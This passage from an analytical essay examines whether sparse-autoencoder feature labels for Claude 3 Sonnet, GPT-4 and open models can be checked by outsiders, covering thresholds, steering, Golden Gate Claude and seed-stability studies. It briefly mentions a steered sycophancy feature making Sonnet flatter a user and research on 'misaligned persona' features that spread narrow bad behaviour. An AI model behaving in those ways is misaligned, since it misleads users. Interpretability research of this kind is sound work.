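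Templeton and colleagues had already partly answered him. They argue that very weak activations mean little, that rounding them to zero can easily remove them, and that the strongest activations affect the model most. They also argue that weak activations often have some connection to the label. For example, the transit infrastructure feature is weakly active on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. A through-hole is a bit like a tunnel because something passes through it, but a reader who saw only that snippet would not guess "transit infrastructure".

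A commenter who had co-authored earlier research with Robert_AIZI agreed that strength matters, because removing weak activations damages the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. But removing the weak ones still does some damage, so the model must use at least some of them. The commenter also pointed out that understanding a feature only at high strength makes it harder to trace how features combine. If a later feature adds the bridge feature to one for positive sentiment, for example, a researcher with that limited understanding of the bridge feature will understand the later feature only when the bridge part is strong.

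As a compromise, Robert_AIZI then suggested treating every feature as off when its activation is below about 50% of its maximum. The features still active would be much easier to interpret, but there might be very few of them. He had already asked Anthropic to calculate how often a token has any feature above a given fraction of its maximum. If most tokens have none, ignoring weak activations would leave researchers almost nothing to study.

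Templeton and colleagues' reply defends the label well for steering but not for monitoring. Monitoring requires a decision each time the feature is active, and most of those activations are weak. Their remark about rounding would help if they said how high the threshold can go before the reconstruction gets worse, but they don't, and an outsider can't work that out without Sonnet's activations.

### Relevant text in the weakest bucket

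A commenter on Stephen Casper's *EIS XIII* (2024), a critical review of Anthropic's paper, reported using the browser to find a problem with thresholds. They opened the page for a feature about advanced AI systems threatening humanity, hoping to see strong activations on text about AI risk and weak ones on only loosely related text. Instead, the weakest bucket included a line of dialogue about machines programmed to "Destroy all technology other than their own".

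A 50% cut-off would discard this example. The commenter thought zero was the only reasonable threshold and suspected that the feature also missed relevant texts entirely.

The commenter admitted to cherry-picking the example, so it shows only that such cases exist. Because Anthropic drew the examples at random within each bucket, a reader could have run a better test by counting how many in the weakest bucket were about AI risk. The count would have given a rough estimate of the feature's specificity at low strength, at least on public text. It wouldn't have confirmed the suspicion about missed texts, because the page didn't include them.

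Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, saw both problems in the paper's charts, where features seemed to "leak" by being active on irrelevant text and unexpectedly weak on relevant text. He thought readers could trust a feature only above roughly 0.3 to 0.4 on the activation scale, and only a small fraction of activations are that high. Joseph Bloom replied that the autoencoder might not be at fault, because the information inside the model could itself be messy.

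If the autoencoder causes the weak activations, a better one should give cleaner features from the same model, but if the model's own representation is messy, cleaner features might describe it less accurately. Researchers could start to distinguish these explanations by training several kinds of autoencoder on the same model activations and checking whether the weak feature activations persist. For Sonnet, only Anthropic could do this.

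### A Rwanda feature that ignores "Rwanda"

Burget also checked which words the features highlighted. In the snippets for a feature labeled "Rwanda", the feature wasn't active on the word "Rwanda" at all, so he doubted that it was really a Rwanda feature. A Los Angeles feature was active on phone numbers with the city's area codes 213 and 323, but more strongly on the digits after the area code, which could belong to a number anywhere.

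A fairly innocent explanation is that a language model reads from left to right, and a feature may record that the text is now about Rwanda, which the model can only detect after reading the name. Templeton and colleagues mention that their California feature is most active on the text after the word "California", and that many of their country features are active on both a country's name and descriptions of it. The simplified tokenizer that Anthropic used for display may also have shifted some of the colours.

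A reader could test the explanation with two short passages, one that names Rwanda at the start and one that describes the country without naming it. If the feature recorded the topic, it should be active after the name in the first passage and gradually become active in the second. Burget had found a good question using only the published snippets, but the browser couldn't run this test because it didn't accept new text.

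### Looking for 22 features in a larger dictionary

In his second check, Robert_AIZI tested whether autoencoders reliably find important features. He took the 22 features from the smallest dictionary in Anthropic's safety appendix and found 7 related ones among the 68 listed from the largest. Since the largest dictionary had 32 times as many features, he concluded that the method doesn't find a consistent set of features. He worried that even if Sonnet had one feature that would solve AI alignment, finding it might depend on the random starting point of the autoencoder's training.

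He matched the features by their descriptions, so the count depends on how strict the reader is:

| Smallest dictionary | His match in the largest | How it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Making weapons or drugs | How to make (often illegal) drugs | Close, but only for drugs |
| Seeming benign but being dangerous underneath | People fooling, tricking or deceiving others | Loose |
| Phishing or spoofing attacks | None | The list has "Contents of scam/spam emails" |
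| Unrealistic beauty standards | None | Nothing similar on the list |

A more generous reader might count 8 or 9, and a stricter one 5 or 6. Either way, most of the 22 would have no match.

The bigger problem is that Anthropic never presented the list as complete, as a commenter objected. The number of matches depends on two unknowns:

$$\text{expected matches} = 22 \times r \times q$$

Here *r* is the share of the 22 features that have a counterpart in the largest dictionary, and *q* is the chance that Anthropic listed a counterpart if it existed. Seven matches would be equally typical if a third of the features had counterparts and Anthropic listed all of them, or if every feature had a counterpart and Anthropic listed a third of them.

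The middle dictionary shows how misleading the method can be. The appendix lists no features from it, so the same check would find 0 matches out of 22. It is very hard to believe that a dictionary four times the size of the smallest had no feature for any of the 22 concepts, especially as Anthropic found San Francisco features in all three dictionaries. It is much more likely that Anthropic didn't search the middle dictionary for the list, or chose not to include what it found.

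Robert_AIZI accepted that the list might be incomplete, but asked how Anthropic had found the features. Their index numbers weren't confined to one range, and some formed neat pairs, such as criticism of left-wing politics and criticism of right-wing politics. He thought this didn't look like random checking, and he was right, since Anthropic mostly searched with prompts on chosen subjects. But a targeted search makes the list an even worse basis for his count, because its contents depend on which prompts the researchers tried in which dictionary.

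Even a complete list of descriptions might not settle the question, because features often split in larger dictionaries. The list includes a feature from the smallest dictionary for "Discussion of biological weapons / warfare". Robert_AIZI matched it to one feature in the largest dictionary, but the list has several other candidates from that dictionary, including features for bioterrorism, terrorists using biological weapons and engineered viruses. It is unclear whether the original feature recurs once, several times or not at all.

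The proper test is to compare the features' directions and see whether each of the 22 has a close neighbour in the largest dictionary. This requires the weights of both autoencoders but not Sonnet itself. Only Anthropic had these weights, so outsiders couldn't take this check further, although later studies ran such comparisons on dictionaries with public weights.

### Features and neurons

Robert_AIZI also questioned Anthropic's evidence that features aren't just copies of neurons. Anthropic found that for 82% of the features in a random subset, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3, and it treated correlations that low as weak. He wrote a short simulation of unrelated features and neurons, using a guess at Sonnet's size, and the highest correlation was below 0.02. He concluded that the real features were far more closely related to neurons than chance would explain.

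His simulation is about right. With 100,000 tokens, the correlation between two unrelated series typically differs from zero by about 0.003, and the largest of 240,000 such correlations would be about 0.015. But features and neurons in a real model respond to the same text, so some correlation is inevitable. A Golden Gate Bridge feature and a neuron that responds to place names would both be active on "Golden Gate" without either being a copy of the other. And at a correlation of 0.3, the neuron accounts for just 9% of the variation in the feature.

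So Anthropic's conclusion holds for most features, although Robert_AIZI was right that the features are not independent of the neurons. The commenter who had worked with him noticed that the figure also implies that 18% of the features had a correlation above 0.3 with some neuron. Anthropic doesn't identify these features, so readers couldn't look them up to see whether any were near-copies of neurons.

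### GPT-4's feature 5140

When Willison wrote about OpenAI's browser, the most interesting feature he had found was number 5140. It seemed to combine the approval of God, patients telling their doctors what they have been prescribed, and reports to the Admiralty. He posted it as a curiosity and drew no conclusion about the other features.

The find is consistent with OpenAI's warning that many features activate with no clear pattern. It also shows that OpenAI hadn't removed all the confusing features from the browser. Removing them all would have made the dictionary seem much easier to interpret.

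Willison's example is almost no evidence of how common such features are, because he picked it for being interesting and doesn't mention how many pages he opened. Someone who pressed the random button 100 times would have a 63% chance of finding at least one feature this puzzling if only 1% of the features were, and would have many to choose from if half were.

Feature 5140 may have a single theme: people answering to an authority. Telling a doctor about prescriptions and passing information to the Admiralty are both ways of reporting to an authority, and God's approval involves one too. This is a guess, and it is easy to invent a theme for any three snippets. To test it, a reader would need to check whether the feature was active on new sentences, such as one about a sailor reporting to the captain, and inactive on similar sentences without an authority. Readers could not do this in the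 browser.

Estimating how many features were confusing would have been much easier, since it needed only the random button and some time. But a search turned up no systematic outside rating of GPT-4's features, and the most specific public report is Willison's, which covers a single feature.

### How steering works

The claim that features cause behaviour needs a different kind of test. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, adopt two conditions for a feature to represent a concept. The feature has to be reliably active when the concept is in the input, and changing the feature has to change the concept's role in the output. Examples from a dataset can only help with the first condition, as Templeton and colleagues acknowledge, so they used steering for the second. It works in four steps:

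1. Run the model as far as its middle layer and pass the activation vector **x** through the autoencoder.
2. Split **x** into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the error, which is everything that the reconstruction misses.
3. In the reconstruction, set one feature to a chosen value and leave the others alone. Researchers call this clamping.
4. Add the original error back, and run the rest of the model on the result.

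Anthropic did this at every token, including those in the user's prompt. Because the error and the other features stay the same, the whole procedure reduces to a simple formula:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here *c* is the chosen value, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the feature's normal activation and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its direction. Steering moves the activation vector along the feature's direction until the feature has the chosen value. Keeping the error is important because it contains up to 35% of the variance, and discarding it might change the model's behavior for reasons unrelated to the feature.

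Anthropic gives the clamped values as multiples of the highest activation it observed for the feature in the autoencoder's training data. These values are often far outside the normal range. In the toy model with two neurons, an Arabic passage had the vector (−1, 1.73), and the bridge feature, with direction (1, 0), was inactive. Suppose the bridge feature's highest observed activation is 2. Clamping it to 10 times that value changes the vector to (19, 1.73). Encoding this new vector would give a very high activation for the bridge feature and zero for the Arabic feature. Sonnet has room for many more directions that barely overlap, so the effect there should be less drastic, but 10 times the maximum is still a huge change.

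The two best-known examples use features whose labels came from reading texts:

- **The Golden Gate Bridge.** With this feature at 10 times its maximum, Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge.
- **Errors in code.** With this feature at 3 times its maximum, Sonnet invented an error message for a correct program that added 1 and 2. At −5 times the maximum, it gave the answer 3 for a version with the misspelled variable "rihgt", as if the mistake weren't there. When the researchers added a prompt for another line of code, it rewrote the function with the spelling corrected.

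This is good evidence for both labels. The researchers had based the labels on texts where the features were active, then used them to predict what would happen on prompts where the features were normally inactive, and those predictions could easily have failed. The code example is particularly convincing because pushing the feature in opposite directions had opposite effects, although Templeton and colleagues admit that the rewriting depended on details of the prompt.

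The paper doesn't report how many features were steered without any useful effect. The steering values were typically between −10 and 10 times a feature's maximum, and the value needed for an interesting result varied from feature to feature. At extremes such as 100 times the maximum, the model usually produced nonsense, such as one token repeated forever. Very strong steering also does little to answer Robert_AIZI's objection, because a feature's effect at 10 times its maximum may be quite different from its effect at a typical strength.

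### Missing comparisons

In *EIS XIII*, Casper mainly criticised Anthropic for relying on cherry-picked demonstrations and not showing that its method was better than existing ones. He had published ten predictions about the paper before it came out, and judged that it fulfilled only the first three. He thought a proper test would start with a preselected list of changes to the model and compare steering with other ways of making them. He also criticised the paper for not discussing earlier research on interpretability illusions, such as the BERT study. His post doesn't report any checks of individual feature pages.

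Some commenters thought this was too harsh. One argued that it was important to learn whether the method worked on a large model at all, and that independent researchers could run some of the other experiments but not this one. That is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's priorities, but outsiders could only run those other experiments on other models, so they couldn't fill the gaps in the evidence about Sonnet.

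The paper does have one small comparison, in an appendix. Templeton and colleagues took seven cases in which steering with a feature had worked. For each, they built a rival direction by subtracting the model's average activations on a few texts without the concept from its average activations on a few texts with it. Steering with the rival direction worked about as well in two cases and failed in the other five. The comparison favours features because it only includes cases where they had worked. The researchers note that the rival method might do as well or better with more texts.

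Another commenter suggested a simple test that was missing, which was to measure whether turning up a feature for sycophantic praise changed Sonnet's score on a standard test of sycophancy. Anthropic had shown that turning up the feature made Sonnet gush over a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses", but a score over hundreds of questions would have been much harder to cherry-pick than one answer.

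### Golden Gate Claude

Later in the week of the paper's release, Anthropic let the public chat with a version of Sonnet that had the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. For about 24 hours, users could reach it by clicking a bridge logo on Anthropic's website. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would suggest paying the bridge's toll if asked how to spend $10, and if asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

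Golden Gate Claude let users choose the prompts, which neither feature browser allowed. They could test the claim that turning up one feature makes the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge even when the bridge is irrelevant, and the conversations they saved support it. In *golden gate claude, round 1* (riceissa, 2024), the model opens by welcoming the user to the bridge and describing the view. Willison (2024) posted a recipe from the model that involves gently wiping away any fog and then pouring warm chocolate over the bridge.

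People tend to save the funny conversations, so saved conversations can't show how often the steering worked. Anthropic wrote that the model's replies to "most queries" mentioned the bridge, but gave no figure. A user could have estimated the rate by listing 50 everyday questions in advance and counting the replies that mentioned the bridge. If all 50 did, the rule of three would put the failure rate for questions of that kind below about 6%. The user could also have asked the ordinary Sonnet, which was publicly available, the same questions to check whether it mentioned the bridge too.

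Other tests were impossible:

- **Other features.** Anthropic chose the bridge, and users couldn't steer anything else. The demo's success therefore doesn't show how many of the other features would have worked.
- **Other strengths.** Users had no dial, so they couldn't find the point at which the feature began to affect the replies, or the point at which the replies fell apart.
- **Other methods.** Users couldn't compare the feature with a random direction of the same strength, or with a direction built from a few texts about the bridge.

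Users also had to trust Anthropic about how the demo worked. Anthropic said it hadn't used a hidden instruction or extra training, and there is no reason to doubt this. But users who saw only the replies would have had trouble distinguishing the demo from a model with a hidden instruction to mention the bridge constantly.

Anthropic called the steering "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. This fairly describes the procedure, which moves the activation vector in a single direction, but the effects on behaviour were far less precise, since the Golden Gate Bridge turned up in recipes and love stories. Bhalla (2024) cites the demo as a compelling qualitative result but considers the link between interpreting a model and controlling it "tenuous in practice".

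### Measuring the effects

Five months later, Anthropic ran many of the measurements that the demo lacked. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes tests of 29 Sonnet features related to social bias and political views. The researchers steered each feature at a range of strengths and recorded the model's scores on tests of bias and general knowledge.

The model retained its general knowledge reasonably well at steering factors between −5 and 5, but lost much of it outside that range. The same limits applied to all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. If these factors are on the same scale as the original paper's, the bridge example, at 10 times the maximum, was well outside that range. This fits the warning on Golden Gate Claude's page that users shouldn't expect "reasonable" responses.

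Some features had the effects you would expect from their labels. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Turning up one for "Multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, without reducing accuracy on the same test.

Other results would have been very hard to predict from a feature's page. The feature for gender bias awareness is active on discussions of professions with few men or few women, so a reader might expect it to make the model less biased. Raising it from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration. Anthropic concluded that the contexts in which a feature is active don't always predict what it does.

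These steering tests are the best evidence on how well the browser's labels predict the effects of Sonnet's features, and the results are mixed. The tests covered only 29 of the millions of features, all on related subjects, and the scores are noisy because the researchers sampled only ten answers per question. In a preliminary comparison, changing the prompt was about as well targeted as steering. Outsiders couldn't repeat any of the tests or extend them to other features.

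Ronge and colleagues lacked the access to test Anthropic's claims on Sonnet, so they tested them on Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders. They extracted features and steered with them, but the results were fragile and depended on the layer, the steering strength and the context. They also had trouble distinguishing features with similar themes. To apply these findings to Sonnet, they have to assume that different models learn similar features, and they call their results "indicative, if not representative" of Anthropic's work. Llama 3.1 8B is small, and steering may be more reliable in a larger model. Anthropic could check this by running the same tests on Sonnet.

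## Releases that let outsiders check more

On the same day as its GPT-4 browser, OpenAI released complete autoencoders for GPT-2 small, a much weaker model whose weights were already public. Anyone can use them to test features on new text, draw random samples and steer the model. Google DeepMind, Alibaba and others have since released similar sets for far more capable open models. Studies of open models have found problems that outsiders couldn't detect from a feature page. In one study, an autoencoder retrained from a different random starting point shared only 30% of its features with the original. These results may not hold for GPT-4 or Claude. For later closed models, outsiders still depend on what the companies choose to show.

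### GPT-2 small: the same method with the weights

GPT-2 small is a good comparison for GPT-4 because OpenAI studied both models in almost the same way. Gao and colleagues used the same type of autoencoder and the same length of text for both, at similar positions in the network. For an outsider, the main differences are model size and how much OpenAI released.

Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* (2024) lets visitors open a random feature, go to any feature by its number, or enter text to see which features respond. The page for a single dictionary, Neuronpedia's *0-RES_POST_128K-OAI* (2024), lists 131,072 features, the dictionary's settings, and the name of its weights file.

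Suppose a reader wants to check a feature from OpenAI's paper that is active on text about pranks, on the phrase "President Prankster" and on a warning about wine puns. "Jokes and tricks" would be a reasonable label. The reader could test it like this:

1. Type a sentence about a prank into the search box. Neuronpedia runs it through GPT-2 small and lists the most active features, which should include this one or something similar.
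2. Write 20 sentences about jokes that avoid the words "prank" and "pun", such as "She swapped the sugar for salt and waited for him to taste his tea."
3. Write 20 sentences about tricks that aren't playful, such as forging a cheque.
4. Run all 40 and count how many activate the feature.

If the feature doesn't activate on the example about salt in the tea, it may respond only to particular words, and the label "jokes and tricks" is too broad. If it also activates on the forged cheque example, its meaning is wider than jokes. Activating on 14 out of 20 joke sentences would put the feature's sensitivity at 70%, with a 95% interval of 48% to 85%. With 140 out of 200, the interval would narrow to 63% to 76%.

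The reader's own sentences might be unusual, so a better test would use every mention of a joke in a large collection of ordinary text. That test needs the weights, which are easy to get. Hugging Face's *GPT2 Small OAI v5 32k resid post SAEs* includes a short program that loads GPT-2 small, one of OpenAI's autoencoders and a stream of text. A reader who recorded every activation on a million tokens would get about 2,000 examples for a feature active on 0.2% of them. A random draw from those examples is a frequency-weighted sample, which Anthropic's browser didn't offer and OpenAI's may not have offered.

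For GPT-4, only OpenAI could run the 40 sentences.

The weights also let outsiders improve on OpenAI's measurements. Gao and colleagues used at most 16 random activations of a GPT-2 small feature to describe it as a word pattern, and at most another 16 to measure recall, the fraction of activations the pattern catches. A recall of 0.56 from so few examples is a very rough estimate, and an outsider could repeat the measurement with thousands.

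Anyone who has downloaded a dictionary's weights can also keep using them if the publisher takes its browser offline. Neuronpedia still lists OpenAI's June 2024 autoencoders under *GPT2-Small*, next to releases from November 2026.

### Newer models

GPT-2 small can barely hold a conversation, so it isn't much use for studying how an AI assistant behaves. Newer open suites are better. The latest from Google is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December as the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab so far. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data.

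*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The widest have about a million features. The licence lets anyone download, change and share them.

Part of Gemma Scope 2 addresses a gap in the Claude 3 Sonnet browser, which had no conversations in Sonnet's own format. McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two open collections, had the chat versions of Gemma 3 answer them, and fine-tuned autoencoders on the results. Outsiders can now study features for the assistant persona in chat conversations, where those features matter, but only in Gemma.

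Covering every layer also helps, because a single layer may not include every step in a model's reasoning. According to a table in *Llama Scope* (2024), the report on an open suite for Llama 3.1 8B, Anthropic covered one layer with up to 34 million features and OpenAI covered one with up to 16 million, while the open suites covered every layer with at most about a million. The open suites are therefore better for following a computation through the model, but they may miss rare concepts that a larger dictionary would include.

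Alibaba released its counterpart in May 2026. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team describes 14 groups of autoencoder weights for seven models, the largest with 35 billion parameters, again covering every layer. In one example, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, a fault that users might notice. The researchers ranked the features by how active they were on the faulty answer and found a Chinese-language feature, number 6159, near the top. When they suppressed it, the answer stayed in English.

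The Qwen Team picked this example, but Qwen-Scope lets users change the feature and its strength, which Golden Gate Claude did not. Users could collect 100 English prompts that sometimes produce Chinese, suppress the feature at several strengths, and measure how often the Chinese disappears and whether the answers get worse.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Google and Alibaba both trained the autoencoders in these suites on proprietary text, so outsiders can't sample from the text that shaped the features. The paper's own autoencoders, for the chat versions of Qwen3, were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public text collection, so outsiders could repeat the training as well as the tests.

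### Tests that needed the weights

The sensitivity study by Tian and colleagues required running Gemma 2 2B on new text, which a browser doesn't allow. They also checked whether the information on a feature's page predicted its sensitivity. Sensitivity had almost no correlation with how often the feature is active (−0.06), and a correlation of 0.24 with the score for how well a label predicts the feature's activity. A clear, well-labeled page is therefore only a weak sign that the feature catches most instances of its concept.

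With weights, researchers can also damage a dictionary on purpose to see whether a test detects the damage. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes such an audit, using a dictionary from the first Gemma Scope release. In one damaged version, random features replaced the learned ones, and a threshold kept the number of features active on each token about the same (124.5, compared with 124.7 before).

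The random version scored clearly below the original on all six benchmarks in the audit, but it still scored 0.744 and 0.745 on two that test how well features can classify texts. Someone who saw only those two scores might mistake a meaningless dictionary for a mediocre one.

OpenAI's classification test for GPT-4 used individual numbers in the residual stream as its baseline. A random dictionary the same size as OpenAI's would be a stricter baseline, but only OpenAI could build one for GPT-4. With 16 million features, it would have far more chances than the residual stream to contain a good classifier by luck.

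### Retraining with a new random seed

Robert_AIZI's count of 7 matches among 22 Claude 3 Sonnet features couldn't show whether the features an autoencoder finds depend on its random starting weights. With an open model, researchers can test this directly by training two autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets those weights. They then count how many features appear in both.

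The features come out in a different order each time, so they first have to be matched. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used an algorithm that gives each feature one partner in the other dictionary and maximizes the average similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

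Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features each, trained for the small open model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 features shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Some features without a match still had labels that predicted their activity well. One, labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", scored 0.865 on this measure. The closest feature in the dictionary from a second training run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and a label about characters embedded in longer words. The Supreme Court feature would have looked excellent in a browser, even though the second run didn't find it.

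Other studies found more agreement. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report an average similarity of 0.80 for autoencoders of the type OpenAI used, with suitable design choices. This isn't directly comparable with the 30%, which is the share of features that pass the 0.7 similarity threshold. If half the features matched perfectly and the other half had a similarity of 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass.

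The most detailed study is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature in one autoencoder reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared about 75% of the time. Around 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

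| Study | Model | Features in dictionary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 33,000 | 42% shared by two runs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% shared by two runs |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, keeping the 64 strongest features | 16,384 | 52% stable, 10% unstable |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, with a penalty on activations | 16,384 | 81% stable, 0.3% unstable |

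Differences in method probably explain part of the gap. Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries share more features. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared only the decoder directions, a more lenient test than requiring both halves of the autoencoder to match.

The last row of the table shows how much the type of autoencoder matters. Almost no features were unstable in the version with a penalty on activations, the type used for Anthropic's dictionaries. But that version explained 83% of the variance in GPT-2's activations, compared with 89% for the version that keeps the 64 strongest features.

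### What unstable features look like

A reader might be able to recognise some unstable features from their labels. In the GPT-2 study, these features responded mostly to surface details such as capital letters, punctuation and fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable features. Stable features more often had labels about phrases, grammar or broader topics. Given only the labels, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy.

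Unstable features also mattered less to the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable features from the reconstruction, GPT-2's predictions suffered much more than when they removed four times as many unstable ones. (They removed more of the unstable ones because those are active less often.)

This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who reads feature pages, because a feature for a broad concept is more likely to reappear than one for a fragment of text, and it probably affects what the model writes more. But the Supreme Court example shows that a feature with a specific, meaningful label may not reappear.

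Gerasimov and colleagues explain many unstable features as different ways of dividing up the same information. If several related concepts lie in one plane, an autoencoder can reconstruct the plane about equally well using different sets of directions, so two training runs may produce different sets.

They tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time, but the 20 only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, too, unstable features from different runs occupied much the same region even though their individual directions differed. So if a feature doesn't reappear, the model may still represent the information, and the dictionary's description of it may just be one of many.

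Seed tests can also reveal problems that label scores miss. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though many labels still scored well.

As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at around 8%.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B trained on small amounts of data with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, only 2% of the features had a close match in the reference dictionary. With 50 million, 29% did. Yet the dictionaries trained on less data reconstructed the activations nearly as well, and in many configurations their labels scored better than the reference's. A dictionary can apparently have good reconstructions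 and convincing labels even if most of its features would change with more training.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will end up with the same features if there is enough data and certain conditions hold, including that there is only one best set of features and that training finds it. The seed studies suggest that at least one of these conditions fails in practice, since dictionaries trained on identical data still differ. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break down a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

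To run a new seed test, researchers need the model's activations as well as the first dictionary. Gemma Scope 2 includes versions of some dictionaries trained with different seeds, so outsiders can compare them without training their own.

### What this means for GPT-4 and Claude

Neither the 30% figure nor any of the others should be used as an estimate for GPT-4 or Claude 3 Sonnet. Both companies' dictionaries are far larger than those in the seed studies, and larger dictionaries tended to share fewer features. But Anthropic's penalty on activations tended to make features more stable, and OpenAI's dictionary was trained on 40 billion tokens of text, more than any dictionary in the seed studies. Nobody has published a test of how these effects combine at that scale.

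Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error. They also note that each result in their paper either looked similar for GPT-2 and GPT-4 or came from only one of them. Readers can repeat a test that was run only on GPT-2 small, but they can't tell whether the result would hold for GPT-4.

Results from open models can still refute general claims about the method. The insensitive features that Tian and colleagues found in Gemma show that a feature with clear examples and an accurate label can miss many instances of its concept, though GPT-4's feature for things being flawed may not have this problem. Likewise, the Supreme Court feature shows that a feature with a good label may not reappear in every run, though Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature might.

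OpenAI and Anthropic could check this without releasing their models or dictionaries, by retraining a dictionary with a new seed and publishing the share of features that reappear. If retraining the largest dictionaries costs too much, they could start with smaller ones. According to *Llama Scope*, OpenAI also has GPT-4 dictionaries of about 128,000 and 1 million features. Readers couldn't verify the published figure, but they would learn more from it than from any number of feature pages.

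### Later closed models

In 2025, Anthropic published interactive attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. An attribution graph shows which features were active on a single prompt and how they influenced one another and the model's next word. According to McDougall and colleagues, a program first draws a graph of the active features and then removes those that matter little for that word.

The graphs went further than a page of examples because readers could follow a proposed chain of reasoning from start to finish. Readers could also click on a feature in a graph to see texts that activate it. But Anthropic's researchers chose the prompts, and readers couldn't enter their own to see whether the same chain appeared.

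Outsiders can generate their own graphs for some open models. Neuronpedia's page for Qwen3-1.7B has a button for generating a new graph, and the site has a similar tool for Gemma 2 2B. Suppose a graph shows that a model answers a question about Texas using a feature for the state. A reader could reword the question ten times, generate a graph for each version, and check how often that feature still plays a part. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, readers had to trust that the published graph was typical.

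OpenAI's 2025 research on GPT-4o studied "persona" features, which help to explain why training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave more widely. The researchers found these features by comparing feature activations before and after such training. This method is good for finding features related to the change, but it is a poor guide to the typical feature in the dictionary. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because OpenAI has kept both GPT-4o and the dictionary private. They can look for similar features in open models through Andy Arditi's release on misaligned persona features, which Neuronpedia hosts.

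Outsiders can thoroughly test one of Anthropic's more recent methods, natural language autoencoders, but only on other companies' models. The method translates a model's activations into text. It is one of several Anthropic releases on Neuronpedia, and Lin's *Natural Language Autoencoders* presents it as a new collaboration between Neuronpedia and Anthropic. The weights that Neuronpedia has put on Hugging Face are for Google's Gemma 3 27B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Neuronpedia lists 40 models, including OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, but no version of Claude or GPT-4.

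### How the releases compare

Even releases with public weights differ in what visitors can do online. Neuronpedia's *qwen3.5-9b* lets visitors search Qwen-Scope with their own text. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* offers random features for Google's newest open models, but Neuronpedia hasn't enabled searches with visitors' own text for them, so anyone who wants to run new text through those autoencoders has to download them. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-27B* lets visitors open random Gemma Scope 2 features and look features up by number.

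In the table, "with weights" means a reader can do something after downloading the model and the autoencoder. This takes some programming and, for the larger models, expensive hardware.

| Release | All features listed | Random features reachable | Frequency-weighted examples | Own text accepted | Steering possible | Weights available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet browser (2024) | No | Apparently 3,000 | No | No | Only the bridge feature, for a day | No |
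| GPT-4 browser (2024) | No, 65,536 of 16 million | Yes, among those 65,536 | Unclear | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small autoencoders (2024) | Yes | Yes | With weights | Yes | With weights | Yes |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Yes | Yes | With weights | With weights | With weights | Yes |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Yes | Yes | With weights | Yes | With weights | Yes |
| Chanin's Gemma 4 autoencoders | Yes | Yes | With weights | With weights | With weights | Yes |
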